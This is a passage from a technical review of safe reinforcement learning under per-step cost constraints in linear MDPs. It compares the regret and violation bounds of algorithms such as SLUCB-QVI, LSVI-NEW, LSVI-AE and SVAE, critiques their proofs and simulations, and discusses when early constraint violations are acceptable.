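- The theorem would require a much longer first phase. With six features, three steps and ε = 0.1, the expression that does not involve ι already gives more than 19,000 episodes for every δ that the theorem allows.
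- The environment is not a linear MDP in the chosen features, which are position, speed and the two inputs. In a linear MDP, a half-strength input would lead to a random choice between the outcomes of full strength and none. Here it leads to one intermediate speed.
- If the car starts from rest, some of the exploratory actions at distance 0.1 would reach a combined speed of 0.07, which the module blocks. The condition near the safe action would then require ε to be below about 0.088.

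Only two of the six features depend on the action, so the available feature vectors cannot fill a neighbourhood in the five-dimensional hyperplane either. This is not a problem, because all feature differences lie in the same plane and the learner can explore both of its directions.

The simulation suggests that the algorithm can work well with far less exploration than the theorem prescribes, and in an environment that violates its assumptions. It is weaker evidence for the theorem. The absence of lane violations is little evidence about the first phase, because the safety test is valid however long that phase lasts.

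In a summary for general readers, Roknilamouki and colleagues report that the system completed every route without a collision and nearly matched the performance of unsafe methods. The system avoided collisions because of the module, which was in place before learning began. The paper's experiments include no unsafe learner for comparison, and vary only the length of the first phase and the presence of the other car.

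## How much regret the constraint adds

A safety constraint lowers a learner's reward by ruling out some rewarding policies and by making the learner spend time finding out which actions are allowed. Regret measures only the second loss, because its benchmark is the best safe policy.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Suppose there is one state and one step, and the cost threshold τ is 0.5. The known safe action has cost 0.2 and reward 0, a second action has cost 0.8 and reward 1, and the learner can blend the two. The best safe choice is an equal blend, with a reward of 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the best safe policy earns 5,000 and an unconstrained policy earns 10,000. The threshold causes this difference of 5,000, but regret does not include it because regret is measured against the best safe policy. A safe learner that earns 4,700 therefore has a regret of 300, while a learner that ignores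 the constraint and always takes the second action has a regret of −5,000.

If the threshold falls to 0.3, the best safe blend puts a weight of only one sixth on the second action and earns a total of 1,667. The tighter threshold lowers the best safe total by 3,333, before any loss from learning. Shrinking the margin from 0.3 to 0.1 also raises the regret bounds, although a safe learner's regret against the benchmark can now be at most 1,667. Both the drop in the best safe total and the regret matter when setting τ.

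Directly comparing rewards mixes regret with the reward lost by ruling out unsafe policies. In a simulation by Shi and colleagues with three-step episodes, an algorithm without constraints earned an average of 1.78 per episode and violated the constraint in 91% of episodes, while their safe algorithm earned 1.53 with no violations. Without the value of the best safe policy, one cannot tell how much of the 0.25 difference is regret.

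### The upper bounds

Amani and colleagues give their regret as κ√(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, and describe κ as a constant that characterises the safety constraints. The square root is LSVI-UCB's rate, √(d³H⁴K). But κ = 2H/m + 1, where m is the smallest margin, so κ grows with the length of the episode. Written out, the rate is

d^1.5 · H³√K/m.

The safe algorithm's regret bound has a factor of (1 + κ)β where LSVI-UCB's has 2β, which makes it H/m + 1 times as large, or about 34 times for H = 10 and m = 0.3. The bound on average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so guaranteeing the same average regret in this example takes about 1,200 times as many episodes.

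The theorem of Roknilamouki and colleagues reduces this considerably. Apart from random fluctuations and logarithmic factors, their bound is of order (β₁H + β₂H²/m)√(dK). The value radius β₁ is of order dH, so the first part has the rate of LSVI-UCB. The cost radius β₂ is only of order √d, so the second part is of order

dH²√K/m.

Apart from the logarithm inside β₁, the margin appears only in this second part. The separate safety bonus thus improves on the 2021 margin term by a factor of √d · H. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a looser bound, in which 1 + 1/m multiplies √(d³H⁴K). This overstates the margin term by a factor of √d.

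The table shows the ratio of each bound to LSVI-UCB's for d = 5, H = 10, a million episodes, δ = 0.01 and cost noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column also depends on the unspecified constant c in β₁, which is set to 1 here. A larger c would reduce the constraint's relative contribution.

| Margin | Amani and colleagues | Roknilamouki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 | 4.3 |
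| 0.1 | 101 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 501 | 51 |

Both columns compare guarantees, and either algorithm's actual regret may be much lower. Neither theorem's bound gets smaller when a known safe action earns a good reward, whereas the single-step bound of Pacchiano and colleagues does.

### The best unconstrained rate

LSVI-UCB is not the best unconstrained algorithm, so part of the gap between the safe algorithms' regret and the best possible regret is not due to the safety constraint. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020) proved that no algorithm can have regret below the order of dH√T, or d√(H³K). Their model differs slightly from a linear MDP because its features describe a state, an action and the next state together. But He and colleagues use the same lower bound for linear MDPs, and their algorithm LSVI-UCB++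 matches it for large K.

Hu, Chen and Huang (2022) made an earlier, unsuccessful claim to this rate in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The paper now opens with an erratum in which they acknowledge an error in how they built their value estimates. They credit two separate teams, He and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, with reaching the optimal rate first.

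With d = 5, H = 10 and m = 0.3, and without constants and logarithms, the distances from the optimal rate are as follows:

| Algorithm | Rate | Multiple of d√(H³K) |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, no constraint | √(d³H⁴K) | 7 |
| Safe algorithm, 2025 bound | √(d³H⁴K) + dH²√K/m | 18 |
| Safe algorithm, 2021 bound | d^1.5 · H³√K/m | 236 |

The bound of He and colleagues improves on LSVI-UCB's only when K is very large, however. In full, it is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸, up to constants and logarithms. For d = 5 and H = 10, the second term is about 7.8 trillion. An episode yields a reward of at most 10, so the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 780 billion episodes, and it improves on LSVI-UCB's only after about 7 × 10¹⁹ episodes. LSVI-UCB's rate is therefore the more useful comparison for any run that a computer could carry out.

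Shi and colleagues conjecture that a Bernstein inequality, which takes the variance of the noise into account, would also narrow the gap for safe algorithms. LSVI-UCB++ uses one, but it also requires that the value estimate of a state never rises from one episode to the next. A safe learner may violate this requirement when it certifies a new action, because the maximum over a larger set of actions can rise even if no action's estimate does. Capping each state's estimate at its earlier estimate would prevent this without losing optimism, because the earlier estimates are also at least the true value. The rest of the proof would still need adapting. If it could be adapted, the margin term dH²√K/m would be the largest part of the regret, at √H/m times the optimal unconstrained rate, or about 11 times in the example.

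### A lower bound that contains the margin

Could a better algorithm avoid the dependence on the margin? According to a theorem of Shi and colleagues, every safe algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least

R = max{dH√K/(16√2), H/(24m²)},

provided that K ≥ 32R. (In their model the cost may also depend on the next state, and the margin is then smaller by an allowance for that variation.)

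The first term comes from the unconstrained problem, which is the special case where every action has zero cost. It is weaker than the bound of Zhou and colleagues by a factor of √H. The second term is regret from the start of learning, and it does not grow with K.

For d = 5, H = 10 and m = 0.02, the start-up term is 10/(24 × 0.0004) ≈ 1,042, which equals the reward of about 104 perfect episodes. The other term is about 2.2√K after K episodes and reaches the same size at roughly 222,000 episodes. The theorem applies from about 33,000 episodes on, so the start-up term is the larger part of the bound from there until roughly 222,000 episodes.

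| Margin | Start-up term | Episodes until the √K term is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 356 |
| 0.02 | 1,042 | 222,000 |
| 0.005 | 16,667 | 57 million |

The crossover point grows like 1/m⁴. For this d and H, the theorem requires at least 5,000 episodes regardless of the margin, so the start-up term matters only when the margin is below about 0.05.

The proof compares two environments that differ in the cost of one rewarding action. When costs do not depend on the next state, this action costs τ + m in one environment and τ − m in the other. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling the two apart takes at least 1/(4m²) plays of that action, or 625 for m = 0.02.

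But the proof counts these plays in the environment where the action is unsafe, and a learner that respects the per-step constraint will hardly ever make them there. The environments offer only separate actions and no blends of them, so a learner that never violates the constraint would never discover that the action is safe in the other environment and would lose reward there in every episode. The theorem therefore understates the regret on these problems. However, the action sets are not star-convex, so the proof does not show that the start-up regret is unavoidable under the assumptions of the upper bounds.

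Shi and colleagues infer from the theorem that regret must depend on the margin, and they put the gap between their upper bound and the lower bound at a factor of H²√d. That figure treats the margin m as a constant. In a long run, the lower bound no longer contains m, but the upper bound still has 1/m multiplying √K, so the gap grows by a further factor of 1/m, which is 50 for m = 0.02. The theorem does not settle whether a small margin increases a safe learner's regret throughout the run or only at the start.

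### Why a small margin can cost reward throughout the run

This question can be answered with a variation on the one-dimensional problem of Chen and colleagues that uses a star-convex set. The problem has one state and one step. The known safe action has reward 0 and cost τ − m. A second action has reward 1, and its cost exceeds that of the known action by either 2m(1 + ε) or 2m(1 − ε). The learner blends the two actions, choosing the fraction α of the second, and earns reward α.

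1. **What is safe:** the blend satisfies the constraint for α up to 1/(2(1 + ε)) in the costlier environment and up to 1/(2(1 − ε)) in the cheaper one. The two limits differ by more than ε.
2. **What the learner can observe:** until it goes beyond the lower limit, the mean costs in the two environments differ by at most 2mε per round.
3. **How hard the environments are to tell apart:** let the noise be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and set ε = 0.9/(m√K). The average of all K observations has a standard error of 1/√K, so the difference is at most 1.8 standard errors. With δ = 0.01, the learner may go beyond the lower limit in at most 1% of runs in the costlier environment. It then stays below that limit in more than half of all runs in the cheaper environment.
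4. **What this costs:** in those runs the learner loses more than ε per round, and so more than 0.9√K/m in total.

For K = 10,000, the loss is more than 300 if the margin m is 0.3 and more than 900 if it is 0.1. For the best blend to exist, ε must be at most one half, which means K must be at least 3.24/m². At the smallest such K, the loss already exceeds 1.6/m², so the example also establishes the start-up loss for star-convex sets.

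If the choice at the first step decides the reward of all later steps, the loss is H − 1 times as large. Therefore, no algorithm can remove the factor 1/m from the √K term on every problem. The margin term in the 2025 bound is larger than this loss, which is of order H√K/m, by a factor of dH, so only its dependence on the dimension d and the episode length H can be improved further.

A small margin adds this much regret because the second action's cost is close to the known action's, so a small error in estimating the cost becomes a large error in how much of the second action the learner can safely blend in. If the second action's cost were much higher, the best safe blend would be close to the known action, and the learner would have less reward to lose. For the regret to be this large, the best safe action must also lie on the boundary of the safe set.

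### The synthetic simulation

To simulate SLUCB-QVI (d = 5, H = 3, K = 10,000, τ = 0.5), Amani and colleagues had to construct linear MDPs. They chose feature vectors with nonnegative entries that sum to one and gave each coordinate a probability distribution over next states.

The version of LSVI-UCB that was given the cost parameter is the right baseline for measuring how much regret comes from having to learn the constraint. It chooses from the true safe sets, so its regret is measured against the same benchmark as SLUCB-QVI's, and the extra reward it earns equals the difference in regret. The version with a penalty on cost is a weaker baseline because a fixed penalty also applies to costs below the threshold, and a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation.

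The simulation says little about the regret bound, which is uninformative at this scale. Under the assumptions of the theorem, 10,000 episodes of three steps yield a reward of at most 30,000. The radius β is at least 2.3 whatever the constant c is, and with τ = 0.5 the margin is at most 0.5, so κ is at least 13. The main term of the bound is then at least

14 × 2.3 × √(2dHT log(1 + K/d)) ≈ 84,000.

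With a margin of 0.3 and c = 1, the bound would fall below the largest possible loss only after about 560 million episodes. For LSVI-UCB the same calculation gives about 2.6 million.

Amani and colleagues also kept the threshold fixed, so their results do not show how regret changes with the margin. They saw no violations in 20 runs, but that is too few runs to check a failure probability of 1%. Even if 14% of runs contained a violation, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 20.

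### Frozen Lake

In the Frozen Lake experiment, the randomised algorithm RSLUCB-QVI did about as well as CISR after only 10 episodes, even though Amani and colleagues used the best-performing version of CISR's teacher. Reaching the goal gave a return of 6, and every other outcome gave 0.01.

Learning within 10 episodes is much faster than the theorem guarantees. With H = 1,000 and a margin of at most 0.1, κ is at least 20,001. For λ = 1, the regret bound is then more than 500,000 times the largest possible loss.

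The design of the task explains much of this speed. In every state, the move that leads closest to the goal earned 1, and the other three earned 0.01. A learner that maximises its immediate reward heads for the goal without planning ahead. The experiment therefore hardly tests the value estimates, which are the difficult part of the multi-step problem.

The grid experiment is also a weak test of linear function approximation. The feature vectors have 100 entries, one for each state, which is enough to write any transition probabilities on the grid in linear form. The costs are also exactly linear, because each is the probability of entering a danger state. The rewards may not be. A parameter with 100 entries has to match the intended rewards for 400 combinations of state and move, and such a system generally has only an approximate solution.

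Unlike the synthetic simulation, this experiment had no learner that knew the costs in advance, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much reward RSLUCB-QVI lost by having to learn them.

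## When states can be unsafe or no safe action is known

The zero-violation guarantees for multi-step episodes all rely on a known safe action in every state. Some states may have no safe action, so the learner has to avoid them. In other environments, safe actions exist but the learner isn't given one in advance. It will sometimes exceed the threshold, and the aim is to limit the total excess.

### Why caution by small steps fails

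Avoiding an unsafe state can require planning ahead. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call a state potentially unsafe if every action in it has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to another potentially unsafe one. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast may crash whatever the driver does, so the driver has to brake on the straight, where the same speed is harmless.

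A learner with a known safe action explores by blending in a little of a riskier one. This keeps the cost below the threshold, but in a linear MDP the blend has the same next-state probabilities as a random choice between the two actions. Suppose the risky action leads to a state without safe actions half of the time, and the known action never does. A blend with a weight of 1% on the risky action leads there with probability 0.005. With any positive weight, the blend can reach every state that the risky action can, so no such blend is safe if an action counts as safe only when all its possible next states are safe.

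A designer could instead treat the probability of entering a bad state as a cost with a threshold, as in the Frozen Lake simulation of Amani and colleagues. This makes small steps possible again, but the learner will sometimes enter bad states.

### Can a learner avoid states in a linear MDP?

Shi and colleagues argue that in a linear MDP every state can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm can avoid the unsafe ones. They therefore use a different model.

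The claim is false in general, because every tabular problem is a linear MDP and many tabular problems have avoidable states. For a two-dimensional example, suppose the action "stay" has the feature vector (1,0) and always leads back to the current state, while "leave" has the feature vector (0,1) and leads to a bad state. A learner that always stays never reaches the bad state.

The claim does hold under an additional condition. The probability of reaching a given next state is linear in the feature vector and never negative. Suppose this probability is zero for action a and positive for action b. Moving from a's features directly away from b's would make the probability negative, so no action can have the resulting features. The features of an action that avoids a reachable state therefore lie on the edge of the set of feature vectors.

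The Local Point Assumption of Roknilamouki and colleagues makes every point of the feature hyperplane near the known safe action available, so that action lies in the interior. The known safe action then has some chance of reaching every next state that any action can reach at that step. Unsafe states are therefore unavoidable, as Shi and colleagues say. Star-convexity does not make them unavoidable, since the known safe action may lie at a corner, as "stay" does in the example.

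### What LSVI-NEW assumes

The algorithm of Shi and colleagues, LSVI-NEW, uses a linear mixture model. Its features describe a state, an action and the next state together:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), μ_h⟩ and c_h(s,a,s′) = ⟨φ(s,a,s′), γ_h⟩,

where μ_h and γ_h are unknown vectors with d entries. Such a model arises, for example, when a designer has d simulators and the real environment is a mixture of them with unknown weights. The cost belongs to the whole transition, and it must stay within the threshold for every next state that could occur.

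The learner knows the rewards and also receives two kinds of information about safety:

- **A safe subgraph:** all the states and actions that can occur under some safe policy, together with the cost of one transition at each step.
- **The possible next states:** for every state and action, the set of next states with positive probability, though not the probabilities themselves.

Knowing a safe subgraph is a weaker requirement than knowing a safe action for every state, because the subgraph covers only the states that one policy can reach. The list of possible next states lets the learner leave that policy without reaching a state where it knows no safe action.

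Shi and colleagues argue that every safe algorithm needs this list. A learner that wrongly believes an action can lead to an unsafe state will never take that action, even if it is the best one, while a learner that wrongly believes the action cannot lead there may enter the unsafe state. Data alone cannot rule out an unsafe outcome. If an action is tried 1,000 times without reaching an unsafe state, the probability of reaching one could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and more tries would lower this bound but never bring it to zero.

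### Building the safe set backward

In each episode, LSVI-NEW works backward from the last step. It certifies an action in a state if

1. the highest plausible cost is at most the threshold for every possible next state, and
2. every possible next state has at least one certified action at the following step.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a car can drive slowly or fast towards a bend. Driving fast on the straight has a cost of only 0.1. In the bend at high speed, the highest plausible cost is 0.6 for braking hard and 0.9 for not braking. Both exceed the threshold, so the learner may not drive fast on the straight. Braking in the bend at low speed gives information about the same cost parameter, and after enough of it the bound for hard braking at high speed may fall to 0.48. The learner can then certify driving fast on the straight, because it now has a safe action for the bend.

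With high probability, the learner never violates the constraint. The proof is by induction over the steps and requires only the confidence ellipsoid for the cost parameter.

Computation is harder here than when every state has a known safe action. SLUCB-QVI, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, tests actions only in states that have occurred, but LSVI-NEW has to test every state that might occur later, and in a continuous state space there are infinitely many.

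### Optimism when the best route is closed

The best safe policy may pass through states that the learner has not yet certified. Comparing value estimates state by state, as in the proof for LSVI-UCB, is then not enough. Shi and colleagues add three bonuses to the usual one. They reward uncertainty about the cost of

- the action's own transitions,
- any transition that could follow later in the episode, and
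- the transitions of the first action of the episode.

The second of these encourages the car to drive towards places where it can learn about bends. The last is awkward to compute because a backward pass determines the first action at the end, so the learner in effect has to repeat the pass for each candidate first action.

Each bonus has a factor of order H/m. The margin m is now the threshold minus the known cost and minus the largest possible variation in an action's cost across its next states. With a threshold of 0.5, a known cost of 0.2 and a possible variation of 0.25, m is only 0.05. For the same threshold and known cost, the theorem gives no bound if the variation exceeds 0.3.

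The proof also needs star-convexity and a Lipschitz assumption. Under the Lipschitz assumption, safe actions with similar features have similar rewards, and the features of everything that follows them are also similar. The later differences are at most δ times the present one, where δ ≤ 1 and all distances are suitably normalised. This assumption makes small steps useful again, because an action close to the best one leads to states close to the best ones, rather than to the same dangerous states less often.

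The assumption is strong because small differences often grow. A car that reaches a traffic light just before it turns red drives on, while one that arrives a second later has to wait. Shi and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that without it, a learner could choose an action close to the best one and still lose a large reward at every later step.

(In the paper, the bonuses for the action's own transitions and for later ones are proportional to 1/δ, so they are larger in a smoother environment. It is better to set δ = 1 always, which is allowed because an environment that satisfies the assumption for a smaller δ also satisfies it for δ = 1. For δ below 1, one lemma in the proof even bounds a distance by a number that becomes negative as uncertainty vanishes.)

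The regret is of order

d^1.5 · H³√K/m, up to logarithmic factors,

which has the same form as the 2021 bound of Amani and colleagues for problems without unsafe states. The gap in their proof does not arise here. LSVI-NEW regresses on the value estimates that it computed before each past episode, so those estimates cannot depend on the next states observed in that episode. No covering argument is necessary.

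The guarantee applies only to very long runs. LSVI-NEW first explores inside the known safe subgraph for a number of episodes proportional to √K. With d = 5, H = 10 and a failure probability of 1%, this prescribed phase takes up the whole run unless K exceeds about 3.1 million, even if the costs have no noise.

### When nobody knows a safe action

Without a known safe action, some excess is unavoidable, and its total can grow like √K. Suppose one of two actions has a cost of 0.5, which is the threshold, and the other has a cost of 0.51, but the learner does not know which is which. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, even 10,000 observations are too few to tell them apart reliably. Over K = 10,000 rounds, any learner, even one that ignores reward, takes the wrong action more than a quarter of the time on average in at least one of the two cases, for a total excess of more than 25,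 or √K/4.

Xiong and colleagues give an algorithm for tabular problems in which the cost depends only on the state. It treats a state as safe until the data show otherwise, and assumes that an action can lead only to next states already observed after it. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each (T = KH), the hard violation (the sum of all positive excesses) is of order √(ST) + S²AH². The second term bounds the violations caused by transitions the algorithm had not seen before. There are S²AH combinations of state, action, step and next state, and each can be new only once, affecting at most the H steps of one episode.

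### LSVI-AE: optimism about costs

Wei and colleagues extend this approach to linear MDPs with finitely many actions. They assume that every state has a safe action, but the learner does not know it. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, is LSVI-UCB with a different rule for choosing actions. Let ĝ_h(s,a) be the lowest plausible cost minus the threshold. The learner takes the action that maximises

Q_h(s,a) − Z_h · [ĝ_h(s,a)]₊,

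where Q_h includes the ordinary bonus. An action that could still be safe has no penalty, however uncertain its cost. The factor Z_h increases whenever the learner exceeds the threshold at step h, and in episode k it is always at least about k.

The hard violation has two parts:

1. **Wrong estimates.** The true cost exceeds the lowest plausible cost by at most twice the radius times the action's uncertainty. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these errors.
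2. **Deliberate violations.** The learner may take an action that is certainly unsafe if its estimated value outweighs the penalty. A safe action has no penalty and a nonnegative estimated value, and no estimate exceeds H. The lowest plausible excess of the chosen action is therefore at most about H/k, and over all steps and episodes these amounts add up to only about H² log K.

Wei and colleagues give a bound of order H√(dK) on total violation, but their proof supports only dH√K. At each step, the radius of the cost ellipsoid is of order √d and the uncertainties add up to about √(dK), so their product is d√K. For H = 1, this matches the rate for DOSLB, the bandit algorithm of Chen and colleagues that is also optimistic about cost. With d = 5, H = 10 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound stays above the largest possible violation for roughly the first 50,000 episodes.

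The stated regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), the rate of LSVI-UCB. Unlike the regret of the zero-violation algorithms, it does not depend on a margin, because the learner can try an action without first proving it safe.

### The covering argument again

The proof of the regret bound has the same kind of gap as the proof by Amani and colleagues. The value estimate of a state is V_h(s) = Q_h(s,a), where a is the action that the penalised rule selects. This action depends on the cost data, so the rule can select different actions for estimates that are close.

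For example, suppose that in episode 1,000 the penalty factor is 1,000 and a state has two actions, one certainly safe with a Q-value of 0 and the other with a Q-value of 1. If the second action's lowest plausible excess is 0.0009, its penalised value is 0.1, so the learner selects it and V is 1. If the excess is 0.0011, the penalised value is −0.1 and V is 0. Wei and colleagues bound the difference between two value functions by the distance between the feature vectors of the selected actions, and cover the set of all feature vectors with a finite list. Their proof needs the selected actions' feature vectors to be close in every state at once, but the list does not guarantee this.

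A small change to the algorithm closes the gap. Let the value estimate be the penalised maximum itself,

V_h(s) = max_a {Q_h(s,a) − Z_h · [ĝ_h(s,a)]₊}.

This is a maximum over a fixed set of actions, so it changes by no more than the expression in braces. In the example it falls from 0.1 to 0 instead of from 1 to 0. The penalty factor never exceeds about 2K, so a grid finer by a factor of that order is enough, and it adds only a logarithm to the bound. Optimism survives because the best safe action has no penalty, which makes the maximum at least that action's Q-value. The rest of the proof works as before, and the regret bound holds for the changed algorithm. (Wei and colleagues in fact define the class of functions in their covering lemma by this penalised maximum, although their algorithm uses the unpenalised value.)

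The repair depends on a finite penalty. With an infinite penalty, the learner would take the best action among those that might be safe, and the value would jump whenever an action left that set. A finite penalty makes the value function change continuously, but it also leads the learner to commit deliberate violations, which total H² log K.

### Lower bounds and a simulation

Wei and colleagues also state lower bounds of order dH√(HK) for regret and √(HK) for violation. In the environment they construct, each of H states has 2^(d−1) actions. The best action has a cost of 0 and all the others have a cost of 1, so the costs reveal which action is best. With d = 4, each state has eight actions, so a learner that never repeats an unsafe action makes at most seven mistakes per state, however long the run. The construction therefore cannot support a bound that grows like √K. Its costs are also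 not linear in the features.

The dependence on K is still right. If every action is safe, the problem is unconstrained and the regret bound of Zhou and colleagues applies. In the example with costs of 0.5 and 0.51, violation can also grow like √K.

The LSVI-AE simulation uses a 10-by-10 Frozen Lake with 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. LSVI-AE received about as much reward as unconstrained LSVI-UCB, at a much lower cost. A method that lets safe steps offset unsafe ones received little reward and still had substantial violations. The features have one coordinate for each of the 400 state-action pairs, so the experiment does not test whether the learner can generalise between states. The constraint is also lax. Hitting a hazard costs 1, any other move costs −1, and the mean cost must not exceed 0. If these costs apply to the outcome of each move, the learner may hit a hazard with probability up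 to one half at every step.

### SVAE: unsafe states and no known safe action

LSVI-AE needs a safe action in every state, while SVAE, the tabular algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, only needs a safe policy to exist from the initial state. SVAE builds its sets of actions backward, as LSVI-NEW does, but treats uncertainty in the opposite way.

| | LSVI-NEW | SVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that must be within the threshold | Highest plausible | Lowest plausible |
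| Next states that must be safe | All possible ones, known in advance | Those observed so far |
| Actions available at the start | Those in the known safe subgraph | All |
| Typical error | Leaves out safe actions | Includes unsafe actions |

With high probability, SVAE's sets always contain every truly safe action, so the proof of optimism needs neither an enlarged bonus nor a margin. If the learner reaches a state with no candidate action, it ignores the constraint there and maximises reward.

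SVAE's bonus for reward shrinks when the observed rewards and next-state values vary little. Its cost estimate does not use observed variance this way. An action that causes harm once in a thousand tries may show no variation until the harm occurs, so a bound based on observed variance would be misleadingly tight.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret of SVAE is at most of order

√(SAHK · Var⋆) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH².

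Var⋆ is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. A constraint can make learning easier by ruling out paths with random outcomes. Zuo and colleagues construct environments with the same rewards and transitions, where only the costs determine how many random branches are available to safe policies. With b available branches, Var⋆ is b/4. If b is 0, the first term vanishes, and for a fixed environment, regret grows only logarithmically with K.

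C measures how hard it is to recognise the unsafe actions that a safe policy could encounter. An action whose cost exceeds the threshold by 0.1 contributes 1/0.1² = 100. If a harmless-looking action leads, with probability 0.01, to a state whose only action exceeds the threshold by 0.1, it contributes 100/0.01 = 10,000, because the learner reaches that state only about once in a hundred tries. Zuo and colleagues prove that regret must depend on both Var⋆ and C. For the part that depends on C, their upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H√S.

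SVAE's hard violation is of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². If every unsafe cost exceeds the threshold by at least Δ, it is of order SAH/Δ + S²AH², ignoring logarithms. Zuo and colleagues write that their general bound matches LSVI-AE's in the tabular case. But with the corrected rate for LSVI-AE and d = SA, SVAE's main term is smaller by a factor of √(SA).

### Who can accept early violations?

Roknilamouki and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all give autonomous driving as an example, but only Roknilamouki and colleagues guarantee zero violation. Whether a bound on the total excess is good enough depends on what exceeding the limit means in the application.

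If the cost is the probability of some event, the hard violation is an upper bound on the expected number of events beyond those the threshold permits. With 10 states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a million episodes, SVAE's general bound is about 65,000 over 10 million actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a company that sends notifications, that is up to 65,000 additional customers opting out, or 0.65% of messages. The company may well accept this in return for a better system, and it can win some of the customers back, but the same guarantee is worthless if the events are crashes.

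The bounds also assume that the next episode always takes place. A company can keep learning from other customers after one leaves, but a robot wrecked in the first episode cannot start the second. When one violation can end the run, the sum over K episodes no longer measures the possible loss.

There is still a reasonable case for algorithms that tolerate violations. Xiong and colleagues point out that safety-critical applications do not always have known safe actions. Where none are known, requiring zero violations would rule out learning or tempt a designer to declare an action safe without good evidence. Wei and colleagues argue that exploring aggressively early on makes the much longer remainder of the run safer. That argument is persuasive when the same people bear the early risk and get the later benefit, as they might with a heating system that learns one household's habits. It is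 less persuasive in medicine, where the first patients would bear the risk for the sake of later ones.

The timing of violations also matters. In the example with costs of 0.5 and 0.51, each violation is tiny, but they continue throughout the run. An operator who wants to supervise the dangerous part needs it to end. For constraints on whole policies, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, uses unsafe policies only during an initial estimation phase. The total violation in this phase does not depend on the length of the run. A developer could run such a phase on a closed track with a test driver.

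The same two-phase approach could work with the per-step constraint. A learner would first explore in a simulator or under supervision until the ordinary safety test certifies, with a margin, at least one action in every state it may later enter. It would then switch to an algorithm that permits no violations. The certificate would be valid only if the costs are the same in both phases.

LSVI-NEW's zero-violation guarantee suits driving on public roads, but it holds only if the list of possible next states is complete. Nobody can list everything that might happen next in traffic, and the data won't show that a state is missing. The list is much easier to complete for a robot arm in a closed cell or a valve with a few positions.
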